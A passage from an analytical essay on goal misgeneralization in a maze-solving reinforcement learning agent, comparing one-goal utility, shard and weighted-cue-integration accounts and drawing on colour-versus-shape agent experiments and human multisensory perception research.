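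The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner is a much bigger problem. Its variance inflation factor is 1.05, so it hardly overlaps with the other two distances, and dropping it lowers accuracy by 6.5 points. A mouse with fixed values that knows the walking distance to each place should ignore it. Turner and Grietzer also changed this distance in hand-edited mazes and saw the mouse's attraction to the cheese change with it, though they describe those trials as non-rigorous. A member of the team who posts as monte m plotted the mouse's success against the cheese's position relative to the corner and found a clear but nonlinear relationship, while cautioning that it isn't direct evidence of causation. Only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner, so maze size could explain part of the relationship.

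One result that Turner and Grietzer set aside actually favors discounting. Adding the number of steps from the cheese to the corner as a fourth variable raised the accuracy to 84.1 percent, with a positive coefficient of 1.099. They distrust this variable because its coefficient is negative when it is used alone, and because they see no intuitive mechanism behind it. But these mazes have no loops, so the path from the cheese to the corner must pass through the decision square. The number of steps from cheese to corner is therefore the walk to the cheese plus the walk to the corner. On its own, the variable is bound to look discouraging, since it grows with the walk to the cheese. Once the regression holds that walk constant, only the walk to the corner is left, and a positive coefficient means that the mouse is more likely to get the cheese when the corner is farther away. A discounting mouse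 would behave like this. (So would a mouse that blends two cues, if a distant corner is a weaker cue.)

When the same regression includes the fourth variable, the walk to the corner, the coefficient for the straight-line distance from cheese to corner grows in magnitude from −1.405 to −2.181. This counts against discounting, which can't explain the effect of that straight-line distance.

### A more elaborate utility

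Turner and Grietzer propose a utility function that might explain the mouse's behavior. On every turn, the mouse gains value in inverse proportion to its distance from the top-right corner. Reaching the cheese adds a fixed bonus, and future value is discounted. The calculation leaves out the fact that reaching the cheese ends the run, so it includes value the mouse would go on collecting near the corner afterwards.

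An invented case shows how this could work. The mouse stands at a decision square 10 squares from the corner in a straight line, and the cheese is 4 steps away at the end of a side passage. Each turn is worth 1 / (1 + distance), where distance is measured in a straight line to the corner. If the passage points toward the corner, the distance falls to 6 at the cheese and returns to 10 on the way back. If it points away, the distance rises to 14 and returns to 10. At a discount factor of 0.95, the eight turns are worth about 0.73 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. With a sensitivity of 5, that difference would raise a 50 percent chance of going for the cheese to 76 percent. Cheese closer to the corner is more attractive even though the utility and the walking distances are the same in both cases.

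The proposal has trouble explaining what the mouse does when the same side trip happens farther from the corner. A side trip delays the mouse's arrival at the corner, and this delay reduces the value of reaching it more when the corner is close, because that value is barely discounted to begin with. If the mouse has a direct path to the corner and ends the side trip about as far from it as it began, an eight-turn trip loses about 4.5 units of value when the corner is 4 steps away and 2.6 when it is 20 steps away. A bonus large enough to make the mouse fetch the cheese in the training block would therefore make it even more willing to take the same detour farther from the corner. The real mouse tends to do the opposite. Turner and Grietzer doubted that such models would survive "once you crunch the numbers", but thought they deserved a fair test.

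They also point out that choices at the decision square can't show whether the mouse's priorities change as it walks, as they suspect. One choice per maze fits changing priorities and a complicated but stable utility equally well. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to look at several positions in the same maze, as the group did with its maps of move probabilities.

The discounted model predicts that, with fixed values, each step toward the cheese makes the mouse more likely to continue toward it. In the first row of the table above, the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.77. Five steps along that path, the cheese is 5 steps away and the corner is 25, and the probability has risen to 0.92. If those maps showed that the mouse often set out for the cheese and then became more likely to turn back as it got closer, this model would be wrong.

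### Would more varied training leave a single goal?

The critic expected better training to remove the mixed behavior, perhaps after only a slight change. The critic also argued more broadly that as agents get better at their tasks, treating them as pursuing one objective becomes simpler and more accurate than describing them as collections of shards. As a test case, the critic gave even odds that a mouse trained with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method that learns a model of its environment, would find the cheese in more than 90 percent of test mazes.

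Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by a result above 90 percent and very surprised by one above 99 percent. He rejected the idea that the network was too weak to learn a proper goal. A version that Langosco's group trained with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training. He thought a larger network of the same kind would probably not plan better, because searching through possible paths is awkward for a convolutional network. He also cited the network trained with cheese anywhere in a fifteen-by-fifteen block, which still sometimes went to the corner.

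Later experiments support the critic on the outcome and Turner on how much change it takes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained mice in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and varied the share of mazes in which it was somewhere else. With standard training, the mice kept going to the corner until that share reached about 10 percent. In a second game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in 1 percent of training mazes was enough to make the mice go to the cheese instead of the dish. The researchers also tested individual trained mice by moving the cheese around a maze with fixed walls. Mice reached the cheese in more positions when more of their training mazes had separated it from its usual location, and those between the two extremes reached it in some positions and missed it in others.

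The critic said the regression results matter only where the mouse's success rate is well below 100 percent, and called that condition narrow and artificial. The criticism may be right about capable agents, but it doesn't show which rule the mixed mouse was using.

### When the goal is a feature nobody listed

A network's behavior can seem split between two cues when the network is following a third. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which suggests a preference for color over shape.

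Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the setup behind this result. The program shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which erased the line in about half of the mazes and the gem in about a fifth. So in many trials, the agent could see only the gem.

The researchers built a simpler version with five-by-five mazes, no dead ends and objects that stayed visible, which cut training from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them on over 10 million episodes. Agents trained for the same task differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Agents heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20 percent of the time when the other was invisible, so the researchers counted 80 percent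 as a full preference.

Most of the first hundred agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many preferred the line. A fixed preference for color over shape can't explain this, since neither line was yellow.

The explanation lies in how the agent receives color. A picture reaches it as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. Against a black background, the objects appear in these channels:

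| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

During training, an agent could find the yellow line through either the red or the green color channel, because yellow appears in both. Suppose it came to rely on green. If it is offered a yellow gem and a red line, it detects only the gem and goes there, which looks like a preference for color. If it is offered a yellow gem and a green line, it detects both and may go to the line, whose shape it learned in training, which looks like a preference for shape. Its choices look mixed when scored by color and shape, although the agent uses the same detector each time.

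Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on a hundred agents trained with black backgrounds. If the channel matters, agents that prefer a green line to a red line do so because they see red poorly, so they should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference predicted the second with an R² of 0.56, which is a strong relationship, but the researchers had expected a closer fit. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

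The color channel doesn't explain another result. The researchers trained a hundred agents to find a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries any information. Since the agents had no choice of channel, they should have all developed the same preference. But when given a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. The researchers have no explanation for this split. The color channel accounts for much of the apparent preference, and something else accounts for the rest.

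Retraining with a new seed was enough to change an agent's preference. Some agents had no preference between the objects and still found their way to one of them efficiently, so a near-even score doesn't have to come from two competing goals or from incompetence. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Since a new seed can produce a different preference, the result for a single network, such as the maze policy that Mini and colleagues studied, might not describe the next network trained in the same way. (Averages over many training runs raise a separate problem, because they can look mixed when each network is consistent.)

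An experimenter has to think of an unlisted feature before ruling it out. Langosco and colleagues noticed that their coin-game agent might have learned to run to the tall wall at the end of each level instead of simply running right. Both goals fitted its behavior, and it took further experiments to favor running right.

### Can a utility function explain anything?

An obvious objection to the one-goal view is that no result could refute it. If discounting doesn't explain the behavior, a defender can add a value for being near the corner, then more terms until the utility function fits. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes the general point that expected utility can trivially describe any behavior if the utility may depend on the agent's whole history of actions.

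For the maze choice, the trick takes one line. Let P be the probability with which the policy takes a path in a given maze, and define the value of that path as

V = (1/β) × log P

Putting these values into the one-goal formula returns exactly the probabilities they were calculated from. This works even for the invented switching policy described earlier, which takes the cheese path with probability 0.75 in one maze and 0.10 in another where the cheese is two steps farther away. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the cheese path is worth 2.2 more than the corner path in the first maze and 4.4 less in the second. These utilities only restate the choice probabilities in different units, so they don't predict what the policy will do in a third maze.

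The objection is sound against a utility with no restrictions. It has less force against one that a researcher writes down before looking at the data. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) works in this way. It starts from a stated utility, for example +1 if a mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and constructs a model of how an agent with that utility would behave at every level of competence. The measure then depends on how well these models predict what the policy does. An incompetent cheese-seeker can still count as a cheese-seeker, but the utility can't change to suit the mouse. (An agent that systematically avoids the cheese scores as just as goal-directed, since its behavior is no accident either.)

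Fixing the utility doesn't remove every trivial case. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that behavioral definitions of this kind are too permissive unless qualified, because an agent would count as directed toward anything outside its influence. A stone, for example, would count as directed toward cheese. The 2024 measure may already exclude the stone, since under its rules no system is directed toward a utility it can't affect. But according to the 2025 paper, that rule depends on what "affect" means. A mouse, for example, may make real choices that lead to different states with the same utility.

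Langosco and colleagues use a comparison that penalizes elaborate utilities. They ask whether a policy's behavior is more probable if it comes from an agent pursuing some reward or from a "device", a policy described only by what it does. Each possible reward and each possible device has a prior probability. Under any reasonable prior, a simple reward that predicts a policy's choices has an advantage over the device, but a reward tailored to reproduce those choices does not, because it is as specific as the policy itself.

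Turner and Grietzer's case for shards also rests on simplicity. They accept that a stable utility might fit the mouse's behavior, but expect it to be an odd mixture of maze properties that is easier to state as a set of shards with different triggers. They haven't shown this by fitting both kinds of model and counting the parameters. Their account is also open to the same objection, because if a shard's activity can depend on anything in the maze, some pattern of activity will fit any behavior. The same is true of a gate.

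Evidence can contradict a utility function once its form is restricted. A mouse with fixed values for the cheese and the corner, discounted by the number of steps, shouldn't respond to the straight-line distance between them, but the real mouse apparently does. Fixed values for each object also rule out circular preferences, which a policy can have if its goal depends on which objects are present. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report one such circle among the 512 agents trained on the white line: cyan over yellow, yellow over purple, and purple over cyan. The preferences were so slight that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed the circle to chance.

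## The weighted-mixture view: cue integration in human perception

The weighted-mixture formula doesn't specify where its weights come from, but research on human perception offers an explanation. The senses are noisy, and when a person uses two at once, the amount of noise in each predicts how much it influences them.

This theory is about several sources of information on one property, such as the height of an object that a person both sees and touches. Whether it also applies to a mouse that goes to one of two places depends on what the mouse is looking for.

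### Weighting by reliability

Suppose two instruments measure the same length. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent. The first instrument's errors have a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the second's have a standard deviation of 2. A simple way to combine the readings x₁ and x₂ is a weighted average:

estimate = w × x₁ + (1 − w) × x₂

With independent errors, the variance of the estimate is

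variance = w² × σ₁² + (1 − w)² × σ₂²

The variance is lowest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, that is, where 2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² = 0. Solving for w gives

w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The best weight for each reading is therefore proportional to its reliability, the inverse of its variance. Here the reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The variance of the estimate is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than the better instrument's variance of 1. A plain average of the two readings would have a variance of 1.25, which is worse than ignoring the second instrument. If the readings differ by 10 units, the weighted estimate lies 2 units from the better instrument's reading and 8 from the other.

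An ideal observer is a hypothetical perceiver who combines information in the statistically best way. If the noise follows a bell curve and all lengths are equally likely beforehand, the ideal observer's estimate is this weighted average.

### Sight, touch and sound

In 2002, two vision scientists at Berkeley tested whether people weight their senses in this way. Four observers judged the height of a raised bar, which averaged 55 mm. They saw the bar as a three-dimensional pattern of dots in a mirror. They felt it under the mirror with a thumb and finger, while motorized devices pushed back on their fingertips as a solid bar would. This setup let the experimenters present one height to the eye and a different one to the hand. They could also make sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth.

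The observers first used one sense at a time. They compared two bars and chose the taller one, and the experimenters measured how much taller a bar had to be for observers to choose it 84 percent of the time. By touch, this threshold was about 8.5 percent of the bar's height. By sight, it rose from 4 percent with no scatter to 20 percent with the most scatter. Thresholds are proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so they predict the weights before anyone uses both senses together:

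visual weight = T²(touch) / [T²(sight) + T²(touch)]

These average thresholds predict a visual weight of about 0.82 with no scatter and 0.15 with the most.

The observers then compared bars using both senses. In one bar, the seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. The other bar had the same height for both senses, and the experimenters varied it to find the height at which the two bars seemed equal. Suppose the first bar is 58 mm tall to the eye and 52 mm to the hand, and it seems equal to a bar of 57 mm. The visual weight is (57 − 52) / (58 − 52), or 0.83. The measured weights were close to the predicted ones. Because the amount of scatter changed unpredictably from trial to trial and each bar appeared for one second, the observers must have adjusted their weights within that second. None of them noticed the conflict between the heights.

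This result casts doubt on an older interpretation of experiments in which people held a square while looking at it through a lens that made it appear rectangular. The shape they perceived was almost entirely the one they saw. Psychologists called this visual capture, a name that suggests a rule by which sight overrides touch. But a weighted average predicts the same outcome whenever sight is much more reliable than touch, and predicts that touch will dominate when sight is poor enough. One cue can therefore dominate almost completely without gating.

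The two scientists also suggested how the brain could produce this behavior without calculating cue weights. Suppose each neuron responds most strongly to a particular height. A clear view of the bar produces a narrow peak of activity among the visual neurons, and a poor view produces a broad one. If the brain multiplies the visual and touch patterns height by height, the product peaks closer to the narrower pattern's peak. A neural network could work similarly, so its behavior might fit the weighting rule even if researchers found no stored cue weights inside it.

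Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, tested the same rule on sight and sound. When a ventriloquist speaks, the voice seems to come from the puppet. They imitated this with brief blobs of light on a screen and clicks from two loudspeakers. They moved the apparent position of the click by changing the delay between the ears, and made vision less reliable by enlarging and blurring the blob. They asked observers to imagine each blob and click as a ball hitting the screen, and to judge which of two presentations was farther to the left.

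For one observer, the error in locating a blob was about 1 degree for the smallest blobs and 20 degrees for the largest. The error for clicks was about 6 degrees. The weighting rule therefore gives sight a weight of 0.97 with the smallest blobs and 0.08 with the largest. When the experimenters displaced the blob and the click in opposite directions, observers perceived the pair near the blob when it was small and near the click when the blob was large. With blobs of intermediate size, the perceived position was close to the average of the two. The predictions fitted the results well, although Alais and Burr had calculated them entirely from single-cue trials, with no free parameters.

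If people's average judgment falls between the blob and the click, they may be blending the two, or they may be relying on sight in some trials and sound in others. Precision helps distinguish these explanations, because blending can make judgments more precise than the better cue alone, while choosing between the cues at random cannot. With the two instruments above, if both are right on average, randomly choosing the better reading 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent of the time gives a variance of 1.6, twice that of the weighted estimate.

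Alais and Burr checked precision in six observers, using blobs that were about as hard to locate as the clicks. With both cues, the observers' errors were smaller than the average of their single-cue errors by a factor of 1.425; the predicted factor was 1.414. Their errors were also smaller than with the better cue alone. This improvement was clear for the group but too small to be statistically significant for most individuals.

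The rule doesn't always fit human behavior so well. Alais and Burr contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Battaglia and colleagues, in which people relied on vision more than the rule predicts. They list several possible reasons for the difference. One is that the conflict in the earlier experiment always had the same direction, so people might have adapted to it. Another is that Alais and Burr had trained their own observers extensively on sounds.

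### Choosing between two labels

When the task is to choose a label, there may be no scale on which to average the cues. Suppose a listener has to decide whether a speaker said "ba" or "da". The sound is three times as likely if the syllable was "ba", while the lip movements are twice as likely if it was "da". If the errors in hearing and lip-reading are independent for any given syllable, the listener can multiply the ratios. This gives odds of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 in favor of "ba", or a probability of 0.60. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

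log-odds of "ba" = evidence from sound + evidence from lips + prior log-odds

The prior log-odds describe how likely each syllable was before the listener heard or saw anything. If they are zero, the sum here is 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41.

Reliability affects this sum because a noisy cue provides weaker evidence. Suppose the length in the earlier example can only be 10 or 14 units, and the better instrument reads 13 while the other reads 11. Each reading is 1 unit from the midpoint of 12, on opposite sides. If the noise follows a bell curve, the evidence from each reading is the difference between the two possible lengths, times the reading's distance from the midpoint, divided by the variance. The better instrument contributes 4 × 1 / 1 = 4 in favor of 14, and the other contributes 4 × 1 / 4 = 1 in favor of 10. The log-odds are therefore 3, which gives the longer length a probability of 0.95. Averaging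 the readings first gives an estimate of 12.6 with a variance of 0.8, and the same log-odds of 4 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 3.

With real syllables, sensory noise isn't the only source of uncertainty. People pronounce "ba" in different ways, so even a perfectly clear recording can be ambiguous. Bejjanki, Clayards and colleagues (2011), in *Cue Integration in Categorical Tasks*, give the ideal weight of a cue in such a choice as proportional to

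separation of the categories / (sensory variance + variance within the categories)

Suppose that blurring a video of a speaker's face raises the sensory variance from 1 to 4. If each syllable always looked the same, the video would lose three quarters of its influence. If the appearance of each syllable also varies, with a variance of 3, the total variance rises only from 4 to 7, and the video loses 43 percent of its influence. Bejjanki and colleagues had eight students label syllables that combined synthetic speech with an animated face. The students relied less on the face as the experimenters blurred it, but the decline was smaller than sensory noise alone would predict.

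Nobody knows exactly which pronunciations a student has encountered over a lifetime, so this experiment could test only the direction of the effect. Bankieris, Bejjanki and Aslin (2017), in *Sensory cue-combination in the context of newly learned categories*, solved this problem by inventing two categories, "taygoo" and "dohkah", which differed in the pitch of a tone and the number of dots on a screen. Participants learned the categories to 90 percent accuracy and then labelled new examples, some with conflicting cues. They gave the tone about 0.08 more weight than a model based only on sensory noise predicted. Their weights differed from those of the full model by 0.03, with a standard error of 0.04, so the data are consistent with ideal weighting but don't rule out a modest departure from it.

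The idea that log-odds add has been around for decades in research on speech. Movellan and McClelland, in *Information Factorization in Connectionist Models of Perception*, describe an experiment by Massaro and Cohen (1983) in which people heard seven sounds ranging between two consonants, each after one of four other consonants. The additive rule gives one listener these probabilities of choosing one of the two answers:

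| Sound | After "v" | After "p" | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 2.17 |
| Fourth | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 2.17 |
| Fifth | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.015 | 2.17 |

The preceding consonant seems to have almost no effect on the fifth sound, but only because the listener is already nearly certain. On the log-odds scale, it has the same effect on all three.

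This pattern doesn't rule out feedback, in which the processing of one cue influences the processing of the other, although some psychologists thought it did. Movellan and McClelland showed that in the networks they analyzed, log-odds can add approximately despite feedback, provided that the two cues have separate channels that meet only at the units producing the response. The maze network's design doesn't separate the cues in this way, since it applies the same filters to the whole picture. An additive rule might still describe its behavior, but that would have to be tested.

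### Evidence strength and cue weight

In the log-odds examples, the evidence already reflects how reliable each cue is, so the ideal observer adds the evidence from both cues, giving each a cue weight of 1. Blurring the ventriloquist's puppet weakens the visual evidence but leaves its cue weight unchanged. By contrast, the weights in an average, such as 0.8 and 0.2, change whenever a cue's reliability changes.

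Barua and colleagues show how to measure the two separately in a model that takes in text and pictures. An experimenter asks the same question with only the text, with only the picture, and with neither. Suppose the log-odds of the answer that the text supports are 2.5 with the text, −1.0 with the picture and 0.5 with neither. The last figure is the prior. Subtracting it from the other two gives evidence strengths of 2.0 for the text and −1.5 for the picture. With cue weights of 1, the log-odds with both should be 2.0 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. (Adding 2.5 and −1.0 directly would count the prior twice.)

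If the log-odds with both cues differ systematically from this sum over many inputs, the model may be giving one cue too much or too little weight. A model can follow the text while giving the picture more weight. Suppose the text has an evidence strength of 3.0 and a weight of 0.6, the picture has an evidence strength of −1.2 and a weight of 1, and the prior is zero. The sum is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, so the model chooses the answer in the text with probability 0.65. Barua and colleagues use this distinction between weight and evidence strength to explain some reports that such models rely too much on text.

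A conflict test alone can't separate a cue's evidence from its weight, because it measures only their product. Evidence of 2 with a weight of 1 has the same effect as evidence of 1 with a weight of 2. Separating them requires trials with only one cue, but the cheese can't be tested alone because every maze has a top-right corner.

When a voice and a face conflict, some listeners go mostly by the voice and others by the face. Those who go by the face may be better at lip-reading, or they may give more weight to what they see. *A reanalysis of McGurk data suggests that audiovisual fusion in speech perception is subject-dependent* (Schwartz, 2010) compared a model that used the same cue weights for all listeners with one that used separate weights for each listener. The second model did significantly better, even after a correction for its extra parameters, so listeners probably differ in their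 cue weights as well as in how well they hear and lip-read.

### Two cues to one reward, or two things worth having

Each of these experiments has one correct answer, such as the height of the bar or the syllable the speaker said. Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026), in *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, note that classic models of cue integration assume that all the cues reflect a single cause. Kayser and Shams (2015), in *Multisensory Causal Inference in the Brain*, likewise derive reliability weighting from the assumption of a common source, which people may abandon when the cues disagree strongly.

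The cheese and the corner, on the other hand, are two places, and a mouse could value reaching both. Averaging two readings of a length may give the best estimate of that length, but averaging makes no sense for outcomes of this kind, because a mouse that went halfway between the cheese and the corner would reach neither.

The mouse could also have the single goal of reaching the reward. In training, the reward was always at the cheese and always in or near the top-right corner. The visible cheese and the usual location would then be two cues to the reward's position, much like the blob and the click. When the cues disagree, the mouse would be uncertain where the reward is, and its choices could be graded even though it has only one goal.

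For example, take the invented maze in which the policy chose the cheese path with a probability of 0.75. Suppose the reward is worth 10, and the mouse's two cues together give a probability of 0.61 that the reward lies along the cheese path. If we ignore the cost of walking, the expected value is 6.1 for the cheese path and 3.9 for the corner path. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the difference of 2.2 gives log-odds of 1.1 and a probability of 0.75. The earlier one-goal policy got the same result by valuing the cheese at 10 and the corner at 9.

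The weighted-mixture account can explain why the mouse is less likely to go for cheese that is farther from the corner, while fixed values discounted by walking distance can't. If the mouse expects the reward to be near the corner, cheese far from the corner is a weaker sign of the reward. The shard account also explains this effect, so the effect doesn't favor the weighted-mixture account over the shard account, or the reverse.

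An ideal observer that weighted cues by their reliability in training would put all the weight on the cheese, which marked the reward exactly. The corner gave only the reward's approximate position. If the cheese was equally likely to be in each of the block's five columns, its column had a standard deviation of about 1.4 squares around the middle one. But in every training maze the reward was both at the cheese and in the top-right block, so training doesn't show which regularity will hold when the cheese is outside that block. A mouse that relied partly on the corner could be making a reasonable guess, or it could have learned a habit unrelated to estimating where the reward is.

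An experimenter could distinguish a mouse that wants one reward from a mouse that values both places by removing uncertainty about where the reward is. Suppose a new mouse learns, in many mazes with cheese and reward in varied places, that a light always marks the rewarded square. The experimenter then puts the light on the cheese. If the mouse is looking for one reward, the probability that the reward lies along the cheese path might rise to 0.99, and the mouse would take that path more than 99 percent of the time. If it values both places, it learns nothing from the light about the value of the corner.

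A move toward the cheese wouldn't settle the question, because the mouse might have come to value the light itself. A better test is whether it makes short detours. Suppose the corner lies two steps off the route to the lit cheese. A mouse that wants only the reward has no reason to go there, but one that values the corner at 9 and loses 0.2 per step would gain 9 for a four-step round trip that loses it 0.8, so it should usually visit the corner first. This test also works if the mouse values the light, since that doesn't make the corner less attractive.

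Whichever account is right, the mouse cannot express a compromise at the decision square, because no path leads partly to the cheese and partly to the corner. The observers in the height experiment also had only two answers, but the experimenters could adjust the second bar until it matched a height between the one the observers saw and the one they felt. A fixed set of labels can also hide a compromise. In the McGurk effect, people who hear one syllable while watching a face say another may perceive a third, and a test that offers only the first two answers would miss this.

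Evidence of blending in a forced choice therefore has to come from the choice probabilities. With human observers, the experimenter estimates these by repeating each trial many times. A network's output gives them directly, so the experimenter can change the strength of one cue and measure how far the log-odds move. Suppose that moving the cheese closer in one maze raises the probability of choosing it from 0.50 to 0.73, an increase of 1.0 in the log-odds. In another maze, the corner cue is weaker and the probability starts at 0.90. An additive rule predicts that the same change in the cheese's evidence will again add 1.0 to the log-odds, raising the probability to 0.96.

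## Can a smooth average distinguish blending from switching?

Averaging over many mazes can make a sharp switch look like a gradual change. For example, a policy might always go to the cheese when the walk from the decision square is short and always to the corner when it is long, with a cutoff that differs from maze to maze. In the four mazes below, the cutoffs are 6, 8, 10 and 12 steps.

| Steps to the cheese | Cutoff 6 | Cutoff 8 | Cutoff 10 | Cutoff 12 | Average cheese rate |
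|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | cheese | cheese | cheese | cheese | 100% |
| 7 | corner | cheese | cheese | cheese | 75% |
| 9 | corner | corner | cheese | cheese | 50% |
| 11 | corner | corner | corner | cheese | 25% |
| 13 | corner | corner | corner | corner | 0% |

The average falls by 25 points per row, although the policy's choice is never in doubt in any of the four mazes.

Noise in a single decision can produce the same curve. Suppose the policy has the same 9-step cutoff in every maze but misjudges each walk by a random error between −4 and +4 steps, with all errors equally likely. It then skips cheese 7 steps away only when it overestimates the walk by more than 2 steps, which happens a quarter of the time. At 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 steps, it again goes to the cheese 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 percent of the time, but here the same curve would appear within each maze.

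An additive rule comes close too. If the log-odds are zero at 9 steps and each extra step lowers them by 0.55, the rates are 90, 75, 50, 25 and 10 percent. In 20 runs at 5 steps, such a policy has about a one in eight chance of choosing the cheese every time, so an experimenter could miss even the difference at the ends of the curve.

The same ambiguity affects Turner and Grietzer's judgment that distance changes the odds smoothly, because their statistics contain only one run per maze. The odds may well change smoothly within each maze, but a sharp cutoff that varied from maze to maze could produce much the same statistics.

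### Runs, inputs and networks

A cheese rate can average over repeated runs in one maze, over different mazes, and over separately trained networks.

Repeated runs in the same maze can differ because the program draws each move from the policy's probabilities. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of runs. If it had that probability in every maze, two runs in the same maze would end the same way 59 percent of the time. If it always reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of mazes and never in the rest, they would always end the same way. The regression on distances rules out the same probability in every maze, but with one run per maze it can't show how close the mouse is to always ending the same way in a given maze. The 17.6 percent of outcomes that the regression gets wrong could come from the random draws or from features of the maze that the three distances leave out.

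Reading the probabilities directly removes the randomness of the draws. Mini and colleagues did this at the decision squares of 100 mazes to measure the effect of subtracting the cheese vector, but they didn't report how the probabilities varied with distance. Turner and Grietzer decided against collecting such data for their regressions because of the work involved.

Differences between mazes remain even when the experimenter reads probabilities. The maze policy's calculation is deterministic, so any error in its estimate of a walk is the same every time it is given the same picture. If it overestimates the walk by 3 steps in one maze, a cutoff of 9 acts like a cutoff of 6. A policy with one cutoff of 9 and fixed errors of +3, +1, −1 and −3 in four mazes therefore behaves identically to the policy in the table, which has cutoffs of 6, 8, 10 and 12.

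An image classifier normally outputs its most probable label, so it gives the same image the same label every time. If it outputs the shape label for 43 percent of images, that fraction comes entirely from differences between images. The fraction would be the same whether the classifier gave the competing labels nearly equal probabilities on every image or gave one label nearly all the probability each time.

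Looking only at the most probable answer can also make a blend look like a switch. If a small change to an input moves the log-odds from 0.2 to −0.2, the probability goes from 0.55 to 0.45 and the answer flips. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* proposes that components of the mouse's network each push for a move, that the last layers combine these pushes, and that the mouse takes the move with the larger total. This could be an additive rule, but a record of only the chosen moves would show abrupt changes of direction. As a test, the author silenced one channel that pushes the mouse upward, in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse's success rate rose from 40 to 52 percent. This shows that the channel influences the mouse, but not whether its push adds the same amount to the log-odds in every maze.

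An average over trained networks can also hide differences between them. If half the networks always follow one cue and half the other, the average is 50 percent, which describes none of them. Something like this happened with the agents trained on a red line, about half of which later pursued the line's shape and half its color. The maze results do little to rule this out, because the thirteen networks in Mini and colleagues' comparison each had a different training block. The coefficient for steps to the cheese is −0.348 in the network trained with a five-by-five block and −1.606 in the one trained with a six-by-six block. One more row and column of cheese positions seems unlikely to cause such a large difference, but a different random seed or chance variation in samples of about 550 mazes might.

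### Errors that add up along a path

The mouse has to make a series of moves to reach the cheese. If each move is right 98 percent of the time and one wrong move loses the cheese, the mouse reaches cheese 10 steps away 82 percent of the time (0.98^10) and cheese 40 steps away 45 percent of the time (0.98^40). The log-odds of success fall from 1.5 to −0.2. A regression on outcomes would give the number of steps a negative coefficient, even though distance has no effect on any single move.

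The calculation understates how often the mouse reaches each goal, since a mouse that takes a wrong turn can often come back. If it recovers from three out of four wrong moves, it reaches one goal 95 percent of the time and the other 82 percent. But some wrong moves can make the mouse miss its goal. In one of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, the mouse heads for the top-right corner from a square only three north of the cheese.

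Turner and Grietzer avoided this problem in their hand-edited mazes by looking only at the first move toward the cheese at the decision square, because that move doesn't depend on later mistakes. Those edits showed that steps do affect the decision itself, but probably by less than the regression coefficient suggests.

The normalized path probability corrects for the length of a path but still averages over its squares. Ten moves with a probability of 0.71 each give 0.71, and so do nine moves at 0.95 and one at 0.05. The mouse is somewhat unreliable everywhere on the first path, while on the second it nearly always turns away at one fork.

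### Hidden states in real mice

Neuroscientists have run into the same ambiguity with live mice. In one standard experiment, a striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to report the side. Correct answers earn water. Mice sometimes get even the easiest trials wrong, and such errors, called lapses, can make up 10 to 20 percent of trials in rodent experiments. The usual model treats them as random:

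P(right) = γ_R + (1 − γ_R − γ_L) × σ(w · x)

Here w · x is a weighted sum of the inputs, such as the pattern's contrast and side. The numbers γ_R and γ_L are the probabilities that the mouse ignores the pattern and turns the wheel right or left anyway, as if it flipped a biased coin before each trial to decide whether to pay attention.

*Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) replaced the coin with a hidden Markov model. The mouse is in one of a few states, each with its own cue weights. After every trial it stays in its state or moves to another with fixed probabilities, so lapses can come in long stretches. Within a state, the log-odds of its choice are a weighted sum of the pattern's contrast, a constant bias, the previous choice and the side of the previous pattern.

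A model with three persistent states and a model with random lapses can produce indistinguishable curves of choice against contrast. The order of the trials separates them, because random lapses are scattered and a biased state lasts. For one mouse, the fitted states looked like this:

| State | Share of trials | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 69% | 90% |
| Biased to the left | 15% | 60% |
| Biased to the right | 16% | 58% |
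| All trials | 100% | 80% |

The overall accuracy of 80 percent doesn't describe the mouse in any of its states.

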